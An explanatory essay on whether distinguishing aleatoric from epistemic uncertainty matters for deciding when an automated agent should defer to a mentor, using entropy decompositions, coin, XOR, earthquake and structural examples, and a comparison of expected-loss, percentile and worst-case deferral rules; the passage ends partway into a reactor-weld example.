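# Does the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matter for deciding when to defer?

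## The two kinds of uncertainty and the choice to defer

In work on automated decision-making, a system, called the agent, defers when it hands a decision to a person or another system, called the mentor, instead of acting on its own judgement. The mentor may know more than the agent, less, or different things. A designer has to decide in advance when the agent should defer. Under one common proposal, this depends on the kind of uncertainty the agent has. It should defer when it lacks knowledge that someone could supply, and act when it faces plain chance.

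An agent defers when it gives up a decision, rather than asking for information and then deciding for itself. Much of the reasoning about uncertainty applies to both deferring and asking, and many of the systems below do something in between, such as requesting a recommended action and then carrying it out.

Either way, asking the mentor for help has a downside. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes the simplest version of the choice. A junior agent can hand a query to a senior agent and take a one-off penalty, or answer alone and risk a larger penalty if the answer is wrong. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study one person overseeing several AI agents. Their model has separate penalties for interrupting that person, for the time an answer takes, and for every period in which a task stays unfinished. If an agent asks something it could have looked up,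 its question may delay another agent's question that only the person can settle.

Deferring on everything also tires the mentor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who criticize current agent design, also argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation degrades the skills needed for oversight.

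So the agent has to limit its requests, and the hard part is choosing when to make them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the same coding agent stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong times.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that a given model treats as irreducible chance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. The names come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Engineers usually write "aleatory" instead of "aleatoric".

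*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. A dictionary settles the second (the word means head), but even the best model of coin tossing gives only probabilities.

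A model here is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the model class is the set of hypotheses the agent can consider. An agent whose model class contains only the hypothesis that a coin is fair will never conclude that the coin is bent, however many heads it sees. Loss is a number that measures how bad an action's result is. Expected loss is the action's average loss over everything the agent is uncertain about. If a wrong call on a coin has a loss of 1 and a right call has a loss of 0, then at even odds the expected loss is 0.5 for either call.

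The definition of aleatoric uncertainty above refers to "a given model", and risk engineers have long argued that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which model is chosen. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with the coin, whose fall becomes more predictable once one knows its full physical state. For now, we can hold the model fixed and examine what the distinction means.

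### The split in bits

A decomposition is a formula that divides an agent's total predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The most common one uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂ (1−*p*). This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 bits when the result is certain.

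Suppose the agent has several models θ in play and gives each some weight. Its prediction for the outcome *y* is the weighted average of theirs. In the form that ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* credits to Depeweg and colleagues, the decomposition reads:

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. It counts as aleatoric because it is the unpredictability that would remain, on average, if the agent learned which model was correct. The second term is the mutual information between outcome and model. It counts as epistemic because it is the number of bits of unpredictability the agent would expect to lose by learning this. It is zero if all the models make the same prediction,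 and it grows as their predictions diverge.

Two agents can both predict heads with probability one half but have different kinds of uncertainty. The first is sure that the coin is fair. It has only one model, with an entropy of 1 bit, so there is no disagreement between models and the split is 1 bit aleatoric and 0 epistemic. The second is sure that the coin is a trick coin, and gives equal weight to "always heads" and "always tails". Each of those models is certain of the result, so each has an entropy of 0. The average of their predictions is still one half, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the whole bit is mutual information and the split is 0 aleatoric and 1 epistemic. An agent that gives equal weight to a coin with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance falls between these two cases.

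| Belief about the coin | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Predicted chance of heads after seeing one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always heads or always tails, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% heads or 10% heads, equally likely | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 82% |

The last column shows what "reducible" means in practice. One observed toss removes all of the second agent's uncertainty but none of the first agent's. On the first toss, though, all three agents would accept the same bets and each have an expected loss of 0.5.

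According to ICLR Blogposts, Wimmer and colleagues do not accept mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty and prefer measures that fall as the set of plausible models shrinks. By those measures, the trick-coin agent has almost no epistemic uncertainty, because it has ruled out every model but two, whereas the mutual information formula above gives it the maximum. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the plausible models, seems the better guide to when the agent should defer, because a single fact would resolve all of its uncertainty.

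### The intuitive rule

Many designers conclude from this that an agent should defer on the epistemic part and act on the aleatoric part. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) implemented a simple version of this rule in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent learns by trial and error, using a single neural network that produces several estimates of how good each action is. Where the estimates differ widely, the agent has not yet learned what to do. When the variance of the estimates passes a fixed threshold and a demonstrator is available, the agent requests an action and follows it. Otherwise it chooses its own action and saves its limited budget of advice.

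One of their test worlds shows why noise seems a poor reason to ask for help. The agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and on any square next to a hole it has a 25% chance of falling in, whatever it does. A good demonstrator might have steered it away earlier, but once the agent is on such a square, no advice can lower that chance.

In these tests, the agent did better than agents that received no advice, advice at random moments, or advice wherever the demonstrator saw a large gap between the best and worst actions. This is decent evidence for requesting help selectively, but weaker evidence for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since none of the three other agents deferred based on its total uncertainty.

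Later work uses the same idea. For agents built on language models, *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) treats epistemic uncertainty as the reason to interact with others and sets aside the environment's randomness as irreducible. In other designs, unfamiliarity triggers deferral. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help on inputs unlike those it has seen, to avoid mistakes it could never undo. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) defers to a mentor when it cannot rule out that something unprecedented will cause disaster, and the share of steps on which it defers shrinks towards zero over time. This decline is a large part of the appeal, because the agent needs the mentor less as it learns, whereas an agent that deferred on noise would keep deferring forever.

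People with no stake in the theory seem to share some of the intuition. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians considered an AI prescribing system in two scenarios, one for each kind of uncertainty, without being told the names. In the aleatoric scenario, 15.3% wanted the system to abstain, compared with 46.9% in the epistemic one, which is a large increase but still less than a majority.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best short argument for the rule. Rewards in some situation may vary a great deal while every model the agent finds plausible recommends the same action, and a query there cannot improve the decision. This argument depends on the models agreeing about what to do, which they can do while disagreeing about much else. The paper also points out that a situation the agent has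 never seen can have an obvious best action. In that case, high epistemic uncertainty would be no reason to call the mentor either.

Some recent systems depart from the rule or even reverse it. The driving agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers both kinds of uncertainty when deciding whether to request expert advice. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which covers the classification of written reviews, recommends more training data where epistemic uncertainty is high and human review where aleatoric uncertainty is high, because readers may legitimately disagree about an ambiguous text.

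The oddest case is Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who use the entropy formula given above with its labels swapped in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*. They compare rival interpretations of what the user wants instead of rival models of the world. They call disagreement between interpretations aleatoric, though the usual reading would call it epistemic, and the agent responds to it by asking the user a question. They call the remaining entropy epistemic, and the agent responds to it by checking databases and other tools. They acknowledge that they use the two words as working labels for where the missing information lies. Sending each question to whoever can answer it is sensible whatever the labels are.

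### A coin under a hand

The US National Research Council's *Review of Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) assessed a method for estimating earthquake risk. The committee that designed the method had insisted on keeping aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout. In the chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the review panel asked whether decision makers need that separation, and gave a coin as a classic example in which the label doesn't matter.

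Before a coin is tossed, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric. After it lands and someone covers it, the result exists but the bettor does not know it, so the same amount of uncertainty is now epistemic. Yet a rational person should accept the same bets at both moments.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty surely makes no difference to a bet on a fair coin. The expected loss of calling heads is 0.5 before the toss, and it is still 0.5 afterward if the agent hasn't seen the result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for an agent that is forced to decide, but they observe that a decision-maker can often refuse, delay, or act to reduce its uncertainty. An agent with a mentor has such options, so the distinction matters to it, because once the coin has landed, someone may have seen the result.

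Suppose the bettor can pay a mentor a fee to make the call. Before the toss, the mentor can do no better than even odds, so deferring saves nothing. After the toss, let *q* be the probability that the mentor has seen the coin. A mentor who has seen it calls it correctly, and one who has not is wrong half the time, so the expected loss from deferring, before the fee, is 0.5 × (1 − *q*). This is *q*/2 less than the bettor's own expected loss of 0.5. With a fee of 0.1, deferring is worthwhile if the mentor has probably peeked (at *q* = 0.6 it saves 0.3) but not if a peek is unlikely (at *q* = 0.1 it saves 0.05). If nobody has lifted the hand, deferring saves nothing, just as before the toss, even though the panel would now classify the uncertainty as entirely epistemic.

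The intuitive rule handles this case badly, and how it fails depends on how the agent models the coin, even when the odds and the mentor are the same. An agent that still models the covered coin as a fair toss computes 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and never defers, even to a mentor who has seen the result. An agent that treats the hidden face as an unknown fact computes 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, like the trick-coin agent, and pays the fee even when nobody has looked.

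A deferral rule could instead use the losses directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best policy in the standard theory of deferral compares the agent's expected loss with the mentor's plus the cost of the query, rather than simply deferring wherever the agent's uncertainty is highest. This comparison doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Once an agent has estimated how well its mentor would do and the cost of asking, does the distinction still matter for deciding when to defer?

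## How the label depends on the model and on what is observed

Many engineers who estimate how likely structures are to fail doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe the world itself. If they are right, it would be harder to say whether the distinction matters for deciding when to defer. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

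Both definitions depend on what someone expects to be able to do. Two engineers can look at the same concrete beam and label the uncertainty about its strength differently without either being wrong, if one has a drill that can take a sample and the other has only the drawings. The two terms are therefore unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a conclusion that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote.

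As with the covered coin, the label can change without anyone learning anything. Before workers pour the concrete for a bridge, no test can show how strong that batch will be, so an engineer treats the uncertainty about its strength as aleatory. Once they have poured it, a core sample could reveal the strength. ICLR Blogposts quotes Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's description of this change: "the character of the aleatory uncertainty 'transforms' into epistemic uncertainty".

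They take this point from Faber, whose *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis* explains that an uncertainty can change type with time and with the scale of the model. A road authority planning for a thousand bridges may treat each one's strength as a random draw, while for the engineer in charge of a single bridge, that strength is an unknown quantity she could measure.

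Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still find the two terms useful within a model, because the terms mark which uncertainties someone could reduce. They also warn that confusing the two can hide dependence between failures.

### Random earthquakes and hidden faults

The National Research Council panel that used the covered coin also discussed a case where the choice of model changes how much of the uncertainty is labeled epistemic but barely changes the prediction. Analysts estimating the earthquake hazard at a site in the eastern United States can treat the surrounding region as a source that produces earthquakes at random, at a constant average rate. Or they can model the faults in the region, whose number, location, orientation, extent and state of stress are all uncertain. Geologists know so little about these faults that both models give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard,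 but the epistemic part is much greater in the fault model.

Suppose, for example, that a random-source model gives a damaging earthquake a 10% chance of striking a site within fifty years. The entropy is 0.47 bits, all of it aleatoric because only one model is being considered. Now suppose a fault model gives a 20% chance that a strained fault lies beneath the site. If the fault exists, it has a 50% chance of rupturing, and if it does not, the site is safe. The overall chance is still 10%, so the entropy is still 0.47 bits. Learning whether the fault exists would leave 1 bit of uncertainty in a fifth of cases and none in the rest, so the aleatoric part averages 0.20 bits and the other 0.27 bits are epistemic. In an even more detailed model, where the stress on the fault determines whether it will rupture, all 0.47 bits would be epistemic. An agent that followed the intuitive rule could act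 under one of these models and defer under another, even though the site and the 10% chance are the same.

The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. It thought earthquake models could reasonably be read this way, as descriptions of the analyst's ignorance of the earth's actual state and laws. On this reading, a long-run frequency, such as how often large earthquakes occur in a generic fifty-year period, is a sensible number to use when the analyst knows nothing more specific.

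The committee under review had accepted much of this. In its report, it called the division "somewhat arbitrary" and cited the statisticians de Finetti and DeGroot for the view that all uncertainty stems from lack of knowledge. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether the division was still worth the effort.

Nuclear safety analysts have a related problem. According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, traditional risk assessments for nuclear plants have randomness built into their structure, which gives analysts some basis for calling an input aleatory. A newer framework uses largely deterministic physics models with many uncertain inputs. Its users classify those inputs by the older criteria, which are harder to apply when nothing in the underlying model is random.

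### One bit of noise, with several causes

The earthquake models differ in several ways at once. A smaller example can separate the effect of what the agent observes from the effect of the models it can consider.

Let *x* and *u* be two fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. The outcome *y* is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (*y* = *x* XOR *u*). Once both coins have landed, *y* is no longer random.

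An agent that sees only *x* finds that *y* = 1 in half of cases, whatever the value of *x*. However much data it gets, it still predicts a 50% chance that *y* = 1, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. All the models that remain plausible give the same 50%, so the whole bit is aleatoric under the entropy formula.

If the agent gets a sensor that reads *u* correctly nine times out of ten, it can predict *y* with 90% accuracy, and its uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. An agent that sees *u* directly and can consider the XOR rule has no uncertainty left.

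Another agent sees both coins but can use only logistic models. Such a model computes a score from a weighted sum of its inputs, here *z* = *a* + *bx* + *cu*, and converts the score into a probability that is above one half when the score is positive and below one half when it is negative. To predict XOR, the model needs negative scores when the coins match and positive scores when they differ. But the two scores for matching coins add up to

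$$z(0,0) + z(1,1) = 2a + b + c = z(1,0) + z(0,1),$$

which is also the sum of the two scores for differing coins. One sum would have to be negative and the other positive, so no choice of weights works. The best fit sets all three weights to zero and predicts 50% everywhere. This agent has all the relevant facts and is left with 1 bit of uncertainty anyway.

| What the agent observes | Models it can consider | Uncertainty after unlimited data | What would reduce it |
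|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | Any | 1 bit | A look at *u* |
| *x* and a 90% reliable reading of *u* | Any | 0.47 bits | A better sensor |
| *x* and *u* | Any | 0 bits | Nothing left to reduce |
| *x* and *u* | Logistic only | 1 bit | A richer model class |

The agent that observes only *x* and the logistic agent end up with the same number and, by the entropy formula, the same label, but they need different help. A mentor who reports *u* removes the first agent's uncertainty but doesn't help the logistic agent, which already has *u* as an input. The logistic agent needs a designer to add a multiple of *x* times *u* to its score. With that term, the score can be strongly negative for matching coins and strongly positive for differing ones, and the uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

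A change in what the agent observes can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total at first. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of object that overlap on one measurement. A classifier with only that measurement cannot tell them apart in the overlap, but a second measurement separates them completely. They point out that extra measurements generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

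In the coin example, suppose a designer gives *u* to the agent that had seen only *x*, and lets it consider all 16 rules that turn two binary inputs into one binary output. Half of these rules output 1 for any given pair of inputs, so before seeing any examples the agent still predicts 50% and has 1 bit of uncertainty. But each rule fully determines the output, so the whole bit is now epistemic. Four examples, one for each pair of inputs, eliminate every rule except XOR. After only three, the agent still predicts 50% for the missing pair.

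When an agent has a mentor, the entropy formula and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition can give opposite labels. If the agent sees only *x* and the mentor can see *u*, a modeller who knows about the mentor should call the uncertainty epistemic under the definition. The formula has no term for the mentor, so it still counts the whole bit as aleatoric.

### Where model bias belongs

Machine-learning researchers disagree about what to call the logistic agent's leftover bit of uncertainty. It is a case of model bias, the error that remains when even the best model in the class cannot match the process that generates the data.

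Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty from a limited model class as epistemic. They compare three predictors: the one the agent has learned so far, the best one in its model class, and the best one possible given the inputs. More data closes the gap between the first and second, but not between the second and third. They classify both gaps as epistemic because both come from not knowing the best possible predictor. A designer could close the gap that remains with more data by choosing a stronger model class.

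On the other side, as ICLR Blogposts explains, some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that the best model in the class would still have after infinite data. Others require as an axiom that all epistemic uncertainty vanish as the data grow to infinity. Either way, model bias must count as aleatoric. For the logistic agent, one camp therefore reports 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and the other reports 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, even though they agree on all the facts.

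Hüllermeier and Waegeman's convention looks better for deciding when to defer, since someone with a better model could remove the uncertainty. But the agent cannot easily apply it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that this kind of uncertainty is very hard to capture, because the agent would have to weigh rival model classes as well as rival models within its own class, which they do not think is feasible in practice. The entropy formula is easy to apply, but it gives the other answer. ICLR Blogposts quotes Schweighöfer and colleagues, who note that the infinite-data definition assumes a model class able to represent the true probabilities. The logistic agent violates that assumption but still computes its bit of "noise".

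A designer can sometimes detect model bias, but not a missing observation, from the agent's own data. The logistic agent's overall record looks faultless, since it predicts 50% and *y* is 1 half the time. But sorting the record by input pair shows that *y* was 1 every time the coins differed and 0 every time they matched. The same check finds no pattern for the agent that sees only *x*, because *y* is 1 half the time for either value of *x*.

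The dispute matters less for large neural networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that such networks are flexible enough to nearly eliminate model bias, but that uncertainty about which of the many possible fits is correct tends to be high, especially where data are sparse. A small network can learn XOR from both coins, but no network can recover *u* from *x*. Using larger models has probably reduced the label's dependence on the model class much more than its dependence on what the agent observes.

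An agent with a more flexible model class is also less certain on the same data. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, a classifier assumes that all positive cases lie inside some rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must run parallel to the axes, the training data determine the labels of two of three new cases, but they determine none if the rectangle may tilt. The agent with the narrower model class has less epistemic uncertainty because its designer assumed more, and the assumption could be wrong.

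### A chatbot that can ask

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the library closes. The town has two libraries, one that closes at five and one at seven, and users ask about each equally often. The chatbot has the correct closing time for each, but it still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the right answer. Asking the user which library they mean would resolve this uncertainty, but more training on similar questions would not help, because the wording does not settle which one the user means.

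ICLR Blogposts describes two ways to label this kind of uncertainty. One can call it aleatoric because, at any fixed point in a conversation, even the best reading of the text so far would leave some doubt about the answer. One can equally call it epistemic, because the chatbot could get more information by asking the user or searching documents.

The example uses a chatbot because its input space, the set of all texts up to some length, stays the same when it asks a follow-up question. The question only moves the chatbot to a different text in that set. By contrast, when an engineer adds a column to a table of data, the space of possible inputs changes, so it is perhaps no surprise that the labels change too. In the chatbot's case, the model class and the true answer can also stay the same. Fixing the label therefore requires specifying both the model and what the chatbot may still do before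 it answers.

ICLR Blogposts adapts a solution to this problem from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who discussed engineering decisions made in stages. The uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking questions, and aleatoric from then on unless the agent thinks of another question. This is consistent, but the label can't help the agent decide whether to ask, because the agent has to make that decision before it can apply the label.

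The same circularity affects deferral. If "epistemic" means "the mentor could reduce this", then "defer when the uncertainty is epistemic" is close to "defer when the mentor could help". This is decent advice, but the agent has to know what the mentor could do before it can assign the label. The entropy formula avoids this circularity only because it doesn't take the mentor into account.

### Whether a relative label is still useful

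Some engineers do not accept that the label is relative. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. They want engineers to keep the two separate because blending them can bias an analysis and lead people to misread its results.

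In Li and colleagues' running example, a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Resistance averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions, the chance of failure is 2.7 in 1,000. Li and colleagues treat this figure as reflecting only aleatory uncertainty. If the engineer is also unsure of the averages and standard deviations, that uncertainty is epistemic.

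A finished structure has one resistance, so the standard deviation of 10 describes a population of similar structures, which someone had to choose. Suppose that the steel comes from many mills, that the mills' averages have a standard deviation of 6, and that structures with steel from the same mill vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8. Together these give the original 10, since 6² + 8² = 10². Part of what looked like the structure's own variability was therefore ignorance of which mill made the steel. An engineer who does not know the mill still calculates a failure probability of 2.7 in 1,000. An engineer who reads the mill's stamp calculates 0.4 in 1,000 if the mill is average, and 3.6 in 1,000 if its steel is weaker by one standard deviation of the mills' averages.

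Li and colleagues nearly accept this. They observe that engineers model the wind load on a building from historical records, so any model of this aleatory load is itself partly epistemic. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) describes a view closer to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's, in which probabilistic methods are mainly a form of book-keeping that keeps probabilities consistent with the engineer's models, observations and other relevant information.

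A relative label can still be useful if everyone states the model they are using, just as speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms, stating the model means fixing the inputs, the outputs, the hypotheses the agent can consider, and the probability distribution that generates the data. Once these and the agent's current beliefs are fixed, the entropy formula gives a single answer, so if two people disagree about the split, at least one of them has made an arithmetic error that they can find.

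The last item on that list, the probability distribution, matters because even for a fixed model, the label depends on the model's assumptions about the world continuing to hold. One can estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses, and also how uncertain that estimate remains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens if somebody might swap the coin between tosses. The earlier tosses may then be little help in predicting the next one, and the estimate of the remaining uncertainty is no more reliable than the estimate of the bias.

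The National Research Council panel accepted that fixing a class of models gives the distinction "some stability". But it argued that if the distinction is to affect decisions, analysts should explain why they chose one type of model, because other equally valid types would lead to different decisions. This seems right, and the comparison with speed fails here because drivers all share the same road, while analysts have nothing comparable that favors the random-source model over the fault model.

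A good fit to past data may not be enough to justify the choice of model, since the two invented earthquake models both give a 10% chance today. Their predictions differ only after an earthquake. In the random-source model, a damaging earthquake leaves the chance for the next fifty years at 10%. In the fault model, the earthquake proves that the fault exists, and the chance rises to 50% (assuming that strain builds up again quickly). So the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty can be tested, because it implies how far predictions should move as evidence comes in. Testing this requires repeated outcomes. Earthquake analysts have very few at any one site, but an agent that makes thousands of similar decisions may have plenty.

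A designer could also choose the model based on who can find out what. It makes sense to model faults individually if someone could survey them, and to model *u* as an unknown fact if the mentor may have seen it. This follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, and is probably the best justification available for a choice of model in deferral problems. But the designer then has to consider what the mentor knows before choosing the model.

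### Chance that nobody could remove

In all the examples so far, a better-informed observer could be less uncertain, but that may not be true of quantum events. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the world before a radioactive atom decays determines when it will decay. If so, de Finetti's view that all uncertainty stems from lack of knowledge is false, and some uncertainty about the future is aleatoric for every possible observer. Other interpretations posit hidden facts that determine the moment of decay, but in the best-known of these, pilot-wave theory, nobody could learn enough of those facts to predict it, so the decision whether to defer is the same as on the standard interpretation.

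Quantum chance would firmly limit how much a mentor can help, because no mentor could predict a future radioactive decay better than its probability allows. The limit disappears once the event is over, because a mentor may have seen the result, as with the covered coin. Quantum chance also wouldn't help classify the uncertainties that most agents face as aleatoric or epistemic. Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about an earthquake comes from quantum events, and a user who asks about "the library" already knows which one they mean.

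## Which decision rules change when the label changes

Two reasonable models can label the same uncertainty differently, so a designer would want the agent to make the same decision under either label. An agent that compares expected losses makes the same choice however it divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but an agent that uses a percentile or a worst case over its models may not.

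### Why the expected loss stays the same

An agent with several models has two layers of uncertainty. It does not know which model is correct, and each model gives only probabilities for the outcome. Suppose the agent gives model θ the weight *w*(θ), and that model gives outcome *y* the probability *p*(*y* | θ). Let ℓ(*a*, *y*) be the loss if the agent takes action *a* and *y* happens. The expected loss of *a* is then the average, over models, of the expected loss under each model:

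$$L(a)=\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\sum_{y} p(y\mid\theta)\,\ell(a,y)=\sum_{y}\Big[\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)\Big]\ell(a,y)$$

The two expressions add the same terms in a different order. The models appear only inside the square brackets, which contain the overall probability of *y*. Relabeling moves uncertainty between the layers but doesn't change the overall probabilities, so it cannot change any action's expected loss or which action has the lowest expected loss.

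*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses this average to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It defines total uncertainty as the expected loss of the agent's best prediction. As in the entropy formula, the aleatoric part is what would remain, on average, if the agent knew the correct model, and the epistemic part is the rest. If a wrong call has a loss of 1, the total is 0.5 for each of the three coins from the first section. The epistemic part is 0 for the fair coin, 0.5 for the trick coin and 0.4 for the coin that favors one side by 90% to 10%.

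Hofman and colleagues also found that a system that may abstain from its most uncertain predictions should ideally measure uncertainty with the same loss that scores the task. Entropy corresponds to the log loss, which few agents face in practice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly argues that once a decision-maker has specified a loss, they can measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action.

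Decision analysts reached the same result much earlier. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, considered an analyst who is unsure how likely a nuclear plant is to fail. She has a distribution over the number she would adopt as the probability if she knew it. For a single event, to be consistent, she must use the mean of that distribution rather than the median, which some had suggested. The same holds for any decision she must make without further information.

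The result requires that the loss depend only on what the agent does and what happens, and that the relabeling not change what the agent believes about its mentor. For example, learning that the mentor may have peeked at the covered coin is more than a relabeling, because it changes what the agent believes about the mentor.

### Percentiles and worst cases

Suppose an agent is about to run a command on a company's server. There is a 1% chance that the command will destroy the company's records, a loss of 100. Deferring costs 2, and the mentor would certainly avoid the disaster. The agent could describe the 1% in several ways:

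- In the random version, the command destroys the records in 1% of cases, for no reason that the agent's models include.
- In the bug version, the agent gives a credence of 0.1 to the server having a bug. If the bug exists, the command has a 10% chance of destroying the records, and otherwise it is safe.
- In the wrong-disk version, the agent gives a credence of 0.01 to the command pointing at the wrong disk. If it does, disaster is certain, and otherwise the command is safe.

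The expected loss of running the command is 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the random version, 0.1 × 0.10 × 100 = 1 in the bug version, and also 1 in the wrong-disk version. The loss from deferring is greater, so an agent that follows the expected-loss rule runs the command in all three.

A designer who wants more caution might have the agent use the 95th percentile of expected loss across its models. This is the lowest value for which the agent is at least 95% sure that the correct model's expected loss is no higher. The random version has only one model, with an expected loss of 1, so the percentile is 1 and the agent acts. In the bug version, a model with an expected loss of 10 has a tenth of the weight, so the percentile is 10 and the agent defers, even though the chance of disaster and the stakes are the same in both versions.

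In the wrong-disk version, all the uncertainty is epistemic, which should make a cautious agent more willing to defer. But the model that predicts disaster has only 1% of the weight, so the 95th percentile is 0, and the agent would run the command even if deferring had almost no downside.

| Version | Expected loss | Median over models | 95th percentile over models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
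| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bug | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong disk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A pessimistic agent, which uses the worst model, acts in the random version and defers in the other two. An agent that uses the median can instead defer too rarely. If the loss from deferring were 0.5, this agent would defer only in the random version, whereas the expected-loss rule would defer in all three.

A designer can also make the agent more cautious by changing the losses instead of using percentiles or worst cases. If destroying the records counts as a loss of 300, the expected loss is 3 in every version and the agent always defers. The label makes no difference here because it does not change the overall probabilities of the outcomes. Percentiles and worst cases are taken across models, so their effect depends on how the designer drew up the list of models.

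Some people would still want the agent to be more careful when the odds are unknown. The usual example, due to Ellsberg, has one urn with equal numbers of black and white balls and another with an unknown mix. Many people prefer the known urn whether they are betting on black or on white. According to *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019), a Bayesian must condemn these preferences as irrational. They would require both black and white to be more probable in the known urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to one for each urn. The survey notes that some find this verdict drastic.

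Ellsberg's urns are a poor guide to the server case. Everyone agrees which urn has the known mix because someone counted the balls. Nobody has made a comparable count for the command, and the agent's odds are "known" in the random version only because the designer left the bug out of the agent's model.

### Rules that use only the epistemic part

The intuitive rule depends on the label by construction, as in the earthquake models. The agent at the server has about 0.08 bits of total uncertainty under the entropy formula. The epistemic part is 0 bits in the random version, 0.03 in the bug version and all 0.08 in the wrong-disk version. If the threshold for deferring were 0.02 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the agent would act in the random version and defer in the other two.

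In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that may abstain on some inputs. To minimize average loss on the inputs it keeps, the predictor should abstain where its total expected loss is highest. If the goal is instead to minimize regret, meaning how much its loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, it should abstain where the epistemic part of the expected loss is highest.

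For designers who want to limit both, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score to threshold is

$$(1-\lambda)\,A+\lambda\,E,$$

where *A* is the aleatoric part, *E* is the epistemic part, and λ lies between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ both parts have equal weight, so only their sum matters and relabeling has no effect. At λ = ¾ a unit of loss counts three times as much if it is epistemic, and the label can decide the outcome.

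Paplhám and colleagues sensibly use regret to evaluate estimates of a predictor's ignorance. As a goal for deferral, regret suits only a mentor who knows the correct model and observes exactly what the agent observes. That mentor's expected loss equals the aleatoric part of the agent's, so deferring removes exactly the epistemic part. Deferring to a mentor who observes more than the agent could reduce the loss more, and deferring to one with a poor model could reduce it less.

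### A reactor weld with different labels

Some nuclear analysts hold that an ambiguous label is harmless if it does not affect a study's findings. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) of PNNL tested whether relabeling affects the findings of a realistic calculation.

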